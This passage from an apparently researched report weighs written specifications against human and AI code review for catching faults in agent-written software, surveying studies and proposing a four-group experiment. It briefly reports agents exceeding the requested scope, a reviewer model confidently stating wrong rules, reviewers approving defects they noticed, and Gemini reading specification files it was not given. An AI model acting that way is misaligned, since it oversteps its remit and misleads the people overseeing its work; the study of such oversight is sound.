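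The participants could judge every program against a written specification, so the experiment measured how well they found departures from it. It provides little evidence about how well a reviewer would do without knowing the shop's rules. The programs were also far smaller than many changes that agents now submit.

In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified 388 findings from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. About 75% were problems that made the code hard to understand or change but didn't affect how the software behaved for its users.

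This figure is a share of the problems reviewers found, so it doesn't show how many they missed. A reviewer who makes three comments about confusing names and one about a wrong refund may have found the only behavioural fault or one of ten. But the result does mean that the number of review comments is a poor measure of failures prevented. Mäntylä and Lassenius concluded that review is most valuable for long-lived software, because somebody will have to modify it later. That benefit would be smaller for a team whose agents rebuild its code instead of maintaining it.

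### How many faults people find in AI-written code

Controlled experiments with AI-written code have been small so far, and their results are not encouraging. In Fakhoury and colleagues' experiment, programmers who judged five candidate programs without help were right only 40% of the time.

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers left at least half of the hidden faults unresolved, although the conditions should have made review easy. Each task involved a single short Python function with a clear description next to the code. Participants could run the function on their own inputs and question the agent. The functions with hidden faults passed all the visible checks, so participants had to look further to find the faults.

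Telling people that a model wrote the code doesn't seem to solve this. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked software engineers' eyes while they reviewed code, some of it labelled as written by a language model. The engineers looked at the labelled code for longer but did not review it more thoroughly, so extra time is weak evidence of a better check. Some participants used the prompt as a guide to what the code should do, which is one way a statement made before the work can help a reviewer afterwards.

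Records from real projects cover far more changes, but they can't show how many faults reviewers missed. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that public projects accept agents' pull requests several times faster than people's and discuss them less. Yet the share of accepted agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones.

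Changes in reviewers' habits may also have nothing to do with agents. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened among 228 developers in repositories without agents, so a before-and-after comparison alone would have made a wider trend look like an effect of agents. Awan did find that descriptions of code changes became 76.8% longer where developers used agents. This could help reviewers if the extra text explains why the code changed and doesn't just list what changed.

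Two studies looked at what happened after a project accepted the code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' accepted pull requests were less likely than people's to introduce faults that developers later fixed. This held throughout the period, though the difference was statistically significant in only one quarter. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that results depended heavily on which agent wrote the code. Compared with a common baseline, the odds that a project would later undo a change were half as high for the best agent and 1.31 times as high for the worst.

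These figures make it hard to argue that accepted agent code is generally worse than human code. But they don't show that reviewers are good at checking it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* raises the possibility that the agents may have received easier and better-specified tasks. The figures also count only the problems somebody noticed. If the shop never realises it is paying for late returns, nobody will fix or undo the refund feature.

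### When the reviewer can't read the code

Some people who supervise agents can't read code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) examines a healthcare practice whose operator had no formal training in software engineering. She used coding agents to build a platform that handled scheduling and payroll and helped with note-taking. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

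The operator described each feature and approved or revised the agent's approach. After the agent wrote the code, automated tests checked it and a separate agent reviewed it. The operator then tried the feature in staging, a private copy of the system. Nothing reached the live system without her approval, and the agents had no access to the live system's data.

Staging worked well for anything she could see. If a scheduling page behaved wrongly, she could notice it without understanding the code, because she knew how the practice worked. The clearest failures were in parts of the system that produced nothing for her to look at:

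- Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If ten of 100 checks never ran and the other 90 passed, such a report would show 100%.
- A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

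In each case, the operator saw a reassuring signal that didn't justify the conclusion she needed to draw. Spending more time trying out pages would not have exposed these faults. She stopped trusting tests just because they passed, so she had failures recreated to see whether the tests caught them.

A person can sometimes check a hidden property by testing it. For example, the operator could find out whether a backup works by restoring it on a spare machine and looking for last week's appointments. She doesn't need to read code to do this, but somebody has to think of the test, and a written requirement that "staff can restore yesterday's records" would make that more likely.

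This is a single case, and Ferris and Bonilla did not measure how many faults the workflow prevented or missed. The operator had also designed much of the process she described. Hidden failures may also be more memorable, since nobody keeps an incident record of a page someone corrected in staging. Still, the case shows that a person can judge one part of a system well while observing almost nothing of another part directly.

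### More code and longer reviews

Even reviewers who can read the code may not have time to read all of it. Chen and Stratton studied this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), using data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' work. They compared firms before and after adopting AI coding agents, relying on differences in when firms adopted them. The method assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

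The August 2026 version of the paper found 30% more lines of code and no significant rise in finished work. The latest version, dated November 14, covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) reports the latest version's results for coding agents.

| Measure | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
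| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Time waiting for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Teams record their work as issues, which they typically mark as resolved once the code is in use. Firms therefore produced much more code but only a little more finished work. The August version attributes this gap to a bottleneck in review and also reports that more of the changes needed revision. MIT Sloan describes a similar pattern in a separate study, where AI tools together raised coding activity by 180% but later human stages, such as reviewing changes, offset part of the gain.

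Longer reviews and more requested changes don't show how many faults escaped. Suppose a firm's reviewers used to catch 60 of the 100 faults in every 100 changes, and after the firm adopts agents they catch 83, in line with the 38.6% rise in comments. If 100 faults still enter review, 17 escape, down from 40, but if 150 enter, 67 escape.

Some of the extra comments may not be about behaviour, since most of the findings Mäntylä and Lassenius classified were about maintainability. A review can also take longer because the reviewer is being careful, the code is confusing, or the reviewer has other work to do.

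Bug reports are closer to what a supervisor wants to know. Woodruff had written that most teams approve the growing volume of code without much thought, but he withdrew this days later after reading the paper. He now thinks reviewers are catching the bad changes and sending them back, which is why so little of the extra code becomes finished work. The figures fit that explanation, but code can also fail to become finished work because it is waiting in a queue, the team abandoned it, or it takes more lines to do the same job.

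The study also has no data on incidents in live systems. A stable number of bug reports could hide a rise in faults that users don't notice or report. Woodruff adds that firms paying to track their engineering work may be more disciplined than most.

A report by Faros AI, which also sells tools to engineering teams, found much worse results. Osmani cites its data on 22,000 developers, in which incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% as teams moved from low to high AI adoption, and merges without review rose by 31.3%. Faros measured incidents, which Chen and Stratton could not, but Chen and Stratton's comparison with firms that adopted agents at other times better separates the effect of AI from other changes. It remains unclear whether agents have increased the number of escaped faults in a typical firm.

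Most teams don't collect the data they would need to tell whether specification or review catches more agent failures in their own code. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that write their code...*, reports on LeadDev's November 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that escape into live use, and 24% said they track no measures of review. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery for 45% of respondents.

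CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in showing that human reviewers can't cope. The answers are also opinions, not measurements. But they agree with Chen and Stratton on the narrower point that review takes longer. Of the respondents, 38% said review cycles had slowed and 25% said they had sped up.

Review also takes time that people could use for specification. *The End of Code Review* puts review at 10–15% of developers' working hours in large organisations. Woodruff reports Chen and Stratton's estimate that firms increased their review labour by 43.4% after adopting agents. If both figures applied to the same firm, review would take up 14–22% of working hours, an increase of roughly two to two and a half hours per developer in a 40-hour week.

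Firms have a strong incentive to shorten review time. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if it speeds up as fast as coding does. Woodruff worries that managers will respond by setting targets for approval time, which reviewers can meet by reading less.

### Is review the best use of the next hour?

Osmani calls review the most leveraged skill in software. Review used to keep up because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Agents now write code faster than people can read it, so progress depends on how quickly a person can become confident that a change is right.

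He thinks people should focus on the code where a mistake would do the most damage, and leave the rest to tests and AI reviewers. A small configuration change might need only an automatic check and a glance. A change to payments would need tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a person responsible for that system. By this standard, the refund feature deserves a careful human review even though the code is short.

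Although review limits how much software a team can finish, another hour of review won't necessarily prevent more escaped faults than another hour of specification. A team can also relieve the bottleneck by sending reviewers fewer, smaller and better-explained changes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company. Respondents rated moving some of the burden to earlier stages among the most useful strategies, along with giving review more resources and directing reviewers to the concerns that matter most.

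Osmani would refuse to review a change unless it comes with a statement of its purpose, test results and proof that someone has run it. He also describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who submits about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen writes detailed plans, lets agents work on them for hours, and relies on an automated check before accepting the result. Osmani thinks this suits a developer working alone but warns that it would be dangerous for a team with many users.

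More review also helps little with intent faults if the reviewer doesn't know the requirement. *The Specification as Quality Gate* gives the example of a program that divides an insurance premium by 365 when the insurer's convention is to use the actual length of the year. The code looks correct to anyone who doesn't know the convention. In the LeadDev survey, 58% of respondents said they understood the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, according to Kerner. But someone can understand what a refund feature is for without knowing the shop's rules. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system.

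A common argument for reviewing finished work is that people often discover what they want by seeing a working result, so a written specification can't replace reviewing the product. The evidence partly supports this. The SHOLIS team found many intent faults only when it tested the complete system, and Andrew Ng noticed confusing screens only once he had a prototype. The healthcare operator judged her own pages in staging.

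These cases support letting someone who knows the purpose try the product. They give much weaker support for having a colleague read the code. Yet teams often look for a reviewer who was not involved in the work. In the public projects that Agarwal, Miller and colleagues studied, 40.1% of agents' pull requests had been examined only by the developer who started the agent, compared with 21.5% of human-written ones examined only by their author. This may be a lack of independent review for implementation faults, but for intent faults, the developer who asked for the work may be the best reviewer available. A team can have the requester try the feature and a colleague read the risky parts of the code.

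What the requester notices also depends on the test data. If the shop's test system contains only this morning's orders, the owner can try refunds without thinking about a time limit. With a copy of last year's orders, the owner may see a return button next to a mug sold eleven months ago and remember the limit.

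## AI reviewers with and without a specification

Many teams now have an AI model review an agent's changes before a person looks at them. The more implementation faults the model finds, the less a person adds by reading the same code.

The second invented project had 4 intent faults and 46 implementation faults. Extra hours of human review prevented 7.3 escaped faults, and the same hours of specification prevented 1.6. If an AI reviewer goes first and removes 80% of the implementation faults but none of the intent faults, about nine implementation faults reach the human reviewer. The extra hours of human review then prevent only 1.8 escaped faults, while specification still prevents 1.6. If the AI reviewer removes 85% of the implementation faults, specification prevents more escaped faults than human review does.

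This assumes that AI reviewers catch most implementation faults and no intent faults. Both assumptions are too simple.

### What a reviewer can find without a specification

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) argues that AI review is circular without a specification, because the reviewer can check the code only against itself, not against what somebody wanted. The agent that wrote the code and the model that reviews it both work from the code, and if they belong to the same model family, they were also trained on much of the same text.

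Zietsman tested this in three small experiments, each using five Python functions with one planted fault apiece. AI models reviewed each function five times, with a neutral prompt and no specification. For comparison, Zietsman ran scenarios, which are tests written in near-plain English, on the same functions, and they caught every fault.

The first experiment used five textbook mistakes, such as getting the leap-year rule for century years wrong. Claude found all five in every run, contrary to what Zietsman had expected. The result shows that the circularity argument is too strong as it stands, because a reviewer without a specification can still compare the code with general knowledge, including how leap years work.

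The faults in the second experiment were faults only by the conventions of a particular trade. One function applied a flat tax rate instead of tax brackets. Another called for aircraft maintenance only when both of two limits had passed, although either should have been enough.

In the first run of this experiment, Zietsman meant to test review without a specification but accidentally supplied one. Each function had a docstring, a short description that programmers place at the top of a function, and the docstrings stated the conventions in a sentence or so. Claude was comparing the code with those descriptions.

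With neutral docstrings, Claude found three of the faults in every run, including the insurance premium divided by 365, and a fourth in four runs out of five. It never found the last one, a function that estimated interest rates between two known points by a method that bond markets don't use. In all five runs, Claude raised an unrelated concern about sorting and called the code correct. Zietsman thinks the three easy faults could still be recognized from clues in the code, such as the number 365.

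The third experiment added reviewers from other companies. The table shows how many of five runs found each fault.

| Fault | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft swapped | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong boundary of the "gas day" in energy trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Cause of an injury accepted as the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong check digit in a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
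| Electricity bill calculated wrongly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The third row concerns the medical coding rule that a code for the external cause of an injury, such as a fall, can't be the principal diagnosis. The function allowed this, and no model detected the error in 20 attempts.

The fuel fault swapped the reserves for jets, which need 30 minutes, and piston aircraft, which need 45. In all five runs, Claude presented the swapped figures as the official rule. This was worse than missing the fault, because someone who didn't know the rule would have become more confident in the wrong code.

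Small clues also changed the results. The gas-day function originally contained an unused line that hinted at the fault. When Zietsman removed it, Amazon Q's score fell from five out of five to two. Gemini's first run had to be repeated because Gemini had read the specification files on the computer.

Five planted faults per experiment are too few to estimate a detection rate. The comparison also favored the scenarios, because their author knew where each fault was. The scenarios' perfect score shows that a test aimed at a fault finds it, but not that a team would have thought of the diagnosis rule in advance. Every function contained a fault, so the experiments don't show how often the reviewers would object to correct code.

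Newer models may know more published conventions than these models from early 2026. But the shop's 30-day limit isn't published anywhere, and Zietsman points out that public experiments can only approximate such rules.

### Reviewers that saw the request

AI reviewers usually have some statement of what the code is for. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), that statement was the original problem report. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed the same 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. The reviewers could read the whole program and run their own tests, but had no internet access.

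All 90 changes had passed the tests of the benchmark they came from. Using stronger tests and a later check of the labels, the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Each model reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before it answers. These are the shares of wrong changes that each one accepted:

| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
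|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

False alarms were much rarer. Opus rejected two of the 35 correct changes at every setting, and Haiku at medium effort rejected the most, at seven.

A reviewer that accepts 45% of wrong changes falls well short of removing 80% of implementation faults. These wrong changes were hard to catch, though, because they had already passed ordinary tests. Shen and colleagues calculate that roughly one in six Django changes that pass the benchmark is wrong. At that rate, Opus at high effort would raise the share of accepted changes that are correct from 83% to 91%.

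Raising a model's effort setting costs little compared with a person's time. Opus caught 11 more wrong changes at medium effort than at low, at about 41 cents for each extra one. At high effort it caught only one more than at medium, for an extra $2.30. Haiku caught 15 more at high effort than at low, for about half a cent extra per review. A team that uses a low setting should probably raise it before paying someone to read more code.

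The reviewers often identified the defect and approved the change anyway. Of the 290 reviews that approved a wrong change, 111 described the defect in their comments, and another 64 described part of it.

One likely reason is that the problem reports often didn't specify the behaviour that the stronger tests checked. A Claude model compared the reports with those tests and judged that the report clearly required the tested behaviour for only six of the 55 wrong changes and did not require it for 32. Opus at high effort accepted one of the six and 17 of the 32. Some of those 17 acceptances may have been reasonable, since the reports didn't state the requirement that the code failed to meet.

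No person checked how the model sorted the reports, and six cases are very few. Two of the three researchers also belong to Trust My Bot, which makes a tool with this kind of review step. However, their finding that no setting is a strong safeguard does little to promote the tool.

An AI reviewer's comments may be more useful to a supervisor than its verdict. A reviewer of the refund feature might note that the code accepts returns at any time but still approve it. The shop's owner would recognise the fault at once. The study doesn't show how many irrelevant comments the owner would have to read to find that one, because the researchers didn't analyse the comments on correct changes that the reviewers accepted.

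*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) tested AI review with and without human help, using CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught more faults than people paid to review code, but it also reported faults that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many faults as it did alone and reported fewer false ones, so they mainly helped by filtering out false alarms. With reviewers like Opus 5.5, which raised few false alarms, a person may contribute more by knowing which of the real observations matter.

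### Why a second model may miss the same fault

A second AI reviewer helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses, and models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. Models that graded other models also overrated the weaker ones, because a grader accepts wrong answers it would have given itself.

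*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even higher rate, with models choosing the same wrong answer 87% of the time on questions they got wrong. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models from different companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people.

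The same pattern appears in code, though these figures may overstate the problem there because multiple-choice questions offer every model the same tempting wrong answers. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs gave 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when all five came from the same model. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as those at the limits of what a program must handle.

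The review study gives a more direct measure of how much reviewers' misses overlap. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong changes, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their misses had been independent, both would have accepted about 13 of the same changes, but they shared 21. A team that ran both would therefore have caught only five more wrong changes than with Opus alone. The two models come from the same company, however, and some of the 21 acceptances may have been defensible.

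### When a different model helps

Models from different companies bring some variety. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models lean towards accepting wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, and that a less similar checker improves results more. This bias is also a reason not to rely on agents auditing their own work, which helped little in Luu's experiment.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The data are also questionable. Song excluded one set of Claude's reviews because most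 of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the data files, and could not verify the remaining Claude records.

Using a different model as the reviewer can do harm if it is weaker than the writer. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote a program, and another inspected it without running it and submitted a final version.

| Writer | Passed without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by Codex GPT-5.5 |
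|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three and broke 13. Xiang and colleagues noticed that harmful reviews tended to replace a working program with a new one, while helpful ones repaired a small flaw. A reviewer would probably do less damage if it only commented, or if the program had to pass the existing tests after each edit.

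### The case for ending human review

Beyond its argument about costs, *The End of Code Review* calls compulsory human review of AI-written code a dead end. It argues that people can't keep up with the volume, and that they approve the code without real scrutiny because it looks right and passes its tests. It says independent agents should review the code instead, and people should step in only when an agent reports uncertainty or a change carries a high risk.

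The paper synthesises earlier research and contains no new experiment. Much of its evidence comes from SWE-bench, where agents solve most of the tasks, but this doesn't show how well they judge solutions. The wrong changes in the study by Shen and colleagues came from SWE-bench Verified, which had counted them all as correct solutions.

To reduce the faults that agents miss, the paper's author, Martin Monperrus, recommends using several agents, possibly with different models, and approving a change only if they agree. He discusses shared blind spots only for security faults, and suggests addressing them with models that specialise in security. But shared blind spots make agreement a weaker safeguard against any kind of fault. Monperrus took part in an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which agents wrote the Knight and Leveson program. Voting reduced failures, but two or more of the 48 programs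 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Whether review catches a fault also depends on how the agents' verdicts are combined. In Zietsman's third experiment, three of the four reviewers approved the swapped fuel reserves, so a majority vote would have let the change through. If any one reviewer could block a change, Gemini's rejection would have stopped it. But that rule would also block more correct changes. If four reviewers, working independently, each wrongly rejected 6% of correct changes, together they would block 22%. No voting rule would have caught the diagnosis fault, which all four missed.

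The paper also recommends that agents say when they are unsure. This wouldn't have helped with the fuel reserves, since Claude was confident and wrong.

Monperrus keeps human review for a few cases, including changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. The refund feature is one of these, as is any work that follows a company's unwritten rules. An agent can't be relied on to flag such a change, because it has no way to see that a rule is missing. A person has to identify this work beforehand, and might as well write the rule down then. Monperrus expects developers to spend more of their time specifying work, so on this point the paper is closer to Zietsman than its title suggests.

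### Something to compare against

Zietsman distinguishes between using a different reviewer, which reduces the errors that the writer and reviewer share, and providing a specification, which gives both of them something outside the code to check it against. Gemini found the swapped fuel reserves because it happened to have the rule already, but a written specification would have given the other models that rule too.

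Giving a reviewer more text doesn't always improve its judgment, however. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 scored almost the same with the original request as without it. The request may have added little, because many of the planted errors were factual mistakes or contradictions that a reader can recognise without it. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examines cases where models reject code that meets the written requirements they are judging it against. According to Zietsman, asking the models to reason step by step made these mistaken rejections more common.

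A test doesn't depend on this kind of judgment, so Zietsman would use tests and scenarios to check behaviour and reserve AI review for structural problems that are hard to test, such as a half-finished move from one design to another. No controlled study has yet shown how well AI reviewers find such problems. The division also doesn't have to be so strict, since Claude found every textbook fault without any help.

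At the shop, a second model might catch the rounding error if the first one missed it, but even ten more couldn't check for the 30-day limit unless the owner wrote it down.

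## How to measure where human effort helps most

The most direct way to compare specification with review is to give people equal time for each on comparable tasks and count the faults that remain. No published experiment with AI agents appears to have done this. According to Wang and colleagues, studies with real users are scarce because they are expensive and hard to scale, so most researchers use benchmarks in which an agent works alone. Those benchmarks leave out the human effort that a supervisor has to allocate.

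### An experiment with four groups

Participants would bring tasks from their own work, so that they have real preferences, including some they haven't written down. A computer would then randomly assign each task to one of four groups.

| Group | Minutes before the agent starts | Minutes after it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum effort | 5 | 5 |
| Specification | 55 | 5 |
| Review | 5 | 55 |
| Split | 30 | 30 |

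Everyone needs a few minutes to write the request and accept the result, so the experiment compares ways to use the other 50 minutes. Including a group that splits this time between specification and review tests whether writing down the rules also makes review more effective.

Researchers need a clear rule for logging the minutes people spend on specification and review. Advance instructions and joint planning, two kinds of oversight that Dhanorkar and colleagues describe, would count as specification, as would answers to the agent's questions. Participants would not watch the agent work, because that time is neither specification nor review.

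All groups should use the same model, harness, permissions, standing instructions and automatic checks, because even one extra paragraph in the prompt can change the results. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a pilot by Qu and colleagues in which a coding agent went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs, but in none when the prompt ended by stating what was in and out of scope.

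Participants' behavior can distort the results of an experiment, even one on real work. METR (2026) had 57 developers submit tasks from their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their time records unreliable.

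In the four-group experiment, people might hold back risky tasks because they could be given only ten minutes to supervise them. Researchers can reduce this problem by collecting the full task list before assigning anything and by counting unfinished tasks in their assigned group. Short, timed sessions would give better time records. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

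### What to count

The main outcome could be the share of tasks with at least one escaped fault. Researchers should also count intent, implementation and conduct faults separately and sort them by severity using written definitions. To find conduct faults, they need the agent's logs and a comparison of files before and after the run.

The minimum-effort group lets researchers estimate how many faults the extra effort prevents. Suppose 60 faults escape across 100 tasks with minimum effort, 35 with an extra 50 minutes of specification per task, and 40 with an extra 50 minutes of review per task. Each kind of extra effort takes about 83 hours in total, so specification prevents 0.30 escaped faults per hour and review prevents 0.24. Without the minimum-effort group, researchers would know that specification left fewer faults, but not whether either use of the time was worthwhile.

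Saving a copy of the work at each stage makes the result more useful. If auditors examine both the agent's first version and the delivered one, they can estimate how many faults entered the work and what share each check missed, which are the quantities in the formula for escaped faults. They need to do this only for a sample of tasks.

False alarms use up time too. A reviewer might ask for a change to correct code, or someone writing a specification might add a requirement that nobody wants. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) uses two measures for AI reviewers that would also work for people. The known-defect detection rate is the share of changes in which at least one comment identifies the known fault. The usefulness rate is the share of all comments that identify the known fault or make another valid suggestion. Researchers need both figures because a reviewer who makes only valid suggestions about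 style scores 100% for usefulness and 0% for detection.

A reviewer can also reduce false alarms by not reporting doubtful findings. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*, warns that an AI review system can look more precise this way, while its report doesn't show how many of the discarded findings were real. The experiment should therefore record the findings that people or tools considered and dropped.

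Delay should be measured separately from human effort, because an hour of effort can hold up a delivery for a day if the work waits for a reviewer. The measurement should run from the request until someone accepts the result, including time spent on repairs.

### Finding out what escaped

Hidden acceptance tests, which neither the agent nor the supervisor sees, are the easiest check to run, but they cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test. Wang and colleagues took agents' solutions that had passed a benchmark's tests and had two AI models compare them with the human reference solutions. Both models found a difference in behaviour in 57% of cases. Many of these differences may be acceptable, since the problem descriptions left some choices open, but somebody has to judge which ones are.

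Experts can audit the work for failures, as long as they don't know which group produced it. Researchers would have to remove the specification, review comments and change history before giving the work to the auditors. They could then ask the auditors to guess which group produced it. If the guesses are mostly right, removing this material wasn't enough to hide the group.

Auditors also make mistakes. In METR's study of open-source maintainers, the maintainers approved 68% of human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, so METR divided their approval rate for agents' changes by 68%. An agent with 34% of its changes approved therefore scored 50%. Mixing known-good work into the audit makes this adjustment possible, but the adjustment doesn't restore the precision lost to inconsistent judgments.

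Auditors' errors can make a real difference between groups much harder to detect. Suppose 20% of tasks in one group and 12% in another have an escaped fault. If auditors recognise 80% of the faulty results and wrongly fault 10% of the sound ones, they will report 24% and 18.4%. The difference shrinks from 8 percentage points to 5.6, and the experiment needs about two and a half times as many tasks to detect it. A second auditor and clear definitions may therefore help more than additional participants.

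Monitoring the work in use can expose faults that tests and auditors missed, but only if the monitoring lasts long enough. A one-month follow-up of the refund feature would end before anyone could return a mug on day 45. Researchers should also examine the refunds the shop paid instead of waiting for complaints, because customers are unlikely to complain about a refund they weren't owed. If an audit finds a serious fault before launch, the team should fix it, but the researchers should still count it as escaped.

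To identify an intent fault with any of these methods, researchers need to know what the person who set the task wanted, so they also have to interview the shop's owner.

The interview can bias the result if researchers ask only what the owner is unhappy with. An owner who spent 55 minutes on a specification has thought of more rules than one who spent five, and may notice more violations. Specification would then look worse because it made people more aware of their wishes. To avoid this, researchers could have experts list cases for each task before it is assigned, then ask owners in every group about all of them. For refunds, the list might include a late return, a partial return and a gift.

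Researchers should ask the owner about these cases after delivery but before showing them the result, because asking before the work would itself help the owner specify it. They should ask again once the owner has tried the result, and record any changed answer separately as a wish the owner discovered by seeing the product. These changed answers would show how much of the owner's intent no amount of earlier questioning is likely to reveal.

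### What a matched benchmark leaves out

*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to match hidden tests with a specification. In each of the benchmark's 186 tasks, an agent receives a written specification and an empty folder and must build a complete program. A software engineer working with a language model writes each task's hidden tests before its specification. The tests check only what a user of the program could observe, so the agent can organise its code differently from the original.

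The engineer then writes a specification that contains enough information to pass every test. Each tested behaviour must appear in the specification or follow from a standard convention, and the tests must cover every behaviour the specification describes. If a test depends on a choice that the specification leaves open, the engineer either states the choice in the specification or relaxes the test. AI reviewers look for remaining mismatches, first by comparing the specification with the tests and then by examining why real attempts failed.

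This work prevents failures caused by bad tests from being counted against agents. Ding and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models had repeatedly failed. Of those tasks, 59.4% had serious problems in their tests or descriptions. In *E2E-SWE*, an AI judge attributed at least one failure to the task itself in only 29 of 744 attempts (3.9%). Correcting those failures would have turned 16 attempts into successes. The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 5, completed 67.7% of the tasks.

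But the same matching hides intent faults. If the refund feature were an *E2E-SWE* task with a test for day 31, the specification would have to state the 30-day limit. If the engineer didn't think of the limit, neither the specification nor the tests would include it, and a program that accepted late returns would pass. The benchmark can't record in either case that someone wanted a limit and failed to mention it. Ding and colleagues deliberately test only the stage after a person has turned their goals into a specification.

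The four-group experiment could use the same method but match the tests to the owner's interview answers instead of the specification. The tests would then include day 31 even if no one wrote the rule down.

### Why simulated users are not enough

A language model could play the owner, which would allow thousands of runs. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how realistic such simulations are by comparing 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 customer service tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 for similarity to human behaviour and ratings, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

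The simulators were too cooperative. They tended to give all their information at the start, expressed little real uncertainty and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. They also rated the agents higher than people did. A simulated shop owner who behaved this way would make specification look easy and would be a poor test of review.

The choice of simulator also affects the result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. That is more than the 8-point difference in escape rates the experiment might be designed to detect.

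Simulated users are still useful for rehearsing the procedure and finding badly designed tasks. Using real people doesn't guarantee real intent either. Zhou and colleagues gave their participants a role to play and a written customer goal, whereas people working on their own tasks have their own wishes.

### Planted faults and mutation testing

Researchers can measure a miss rate more directly by planting faults and counting the ones people miss. Suppose they plant 20 faults in a program, and a reviewer finds 15 of them along with 30 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer caught 75% of both, so the program had 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 real faults and the reviewer missed 10.

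The estimate depends mostly on the assumption that the reviewer catches real faults at the same rate as planted ones. Planted faults are often easier to catch because the person who plants them has to think of them first. If the 30 real faults the reviewer caught were only half of the total, another 30 remain.

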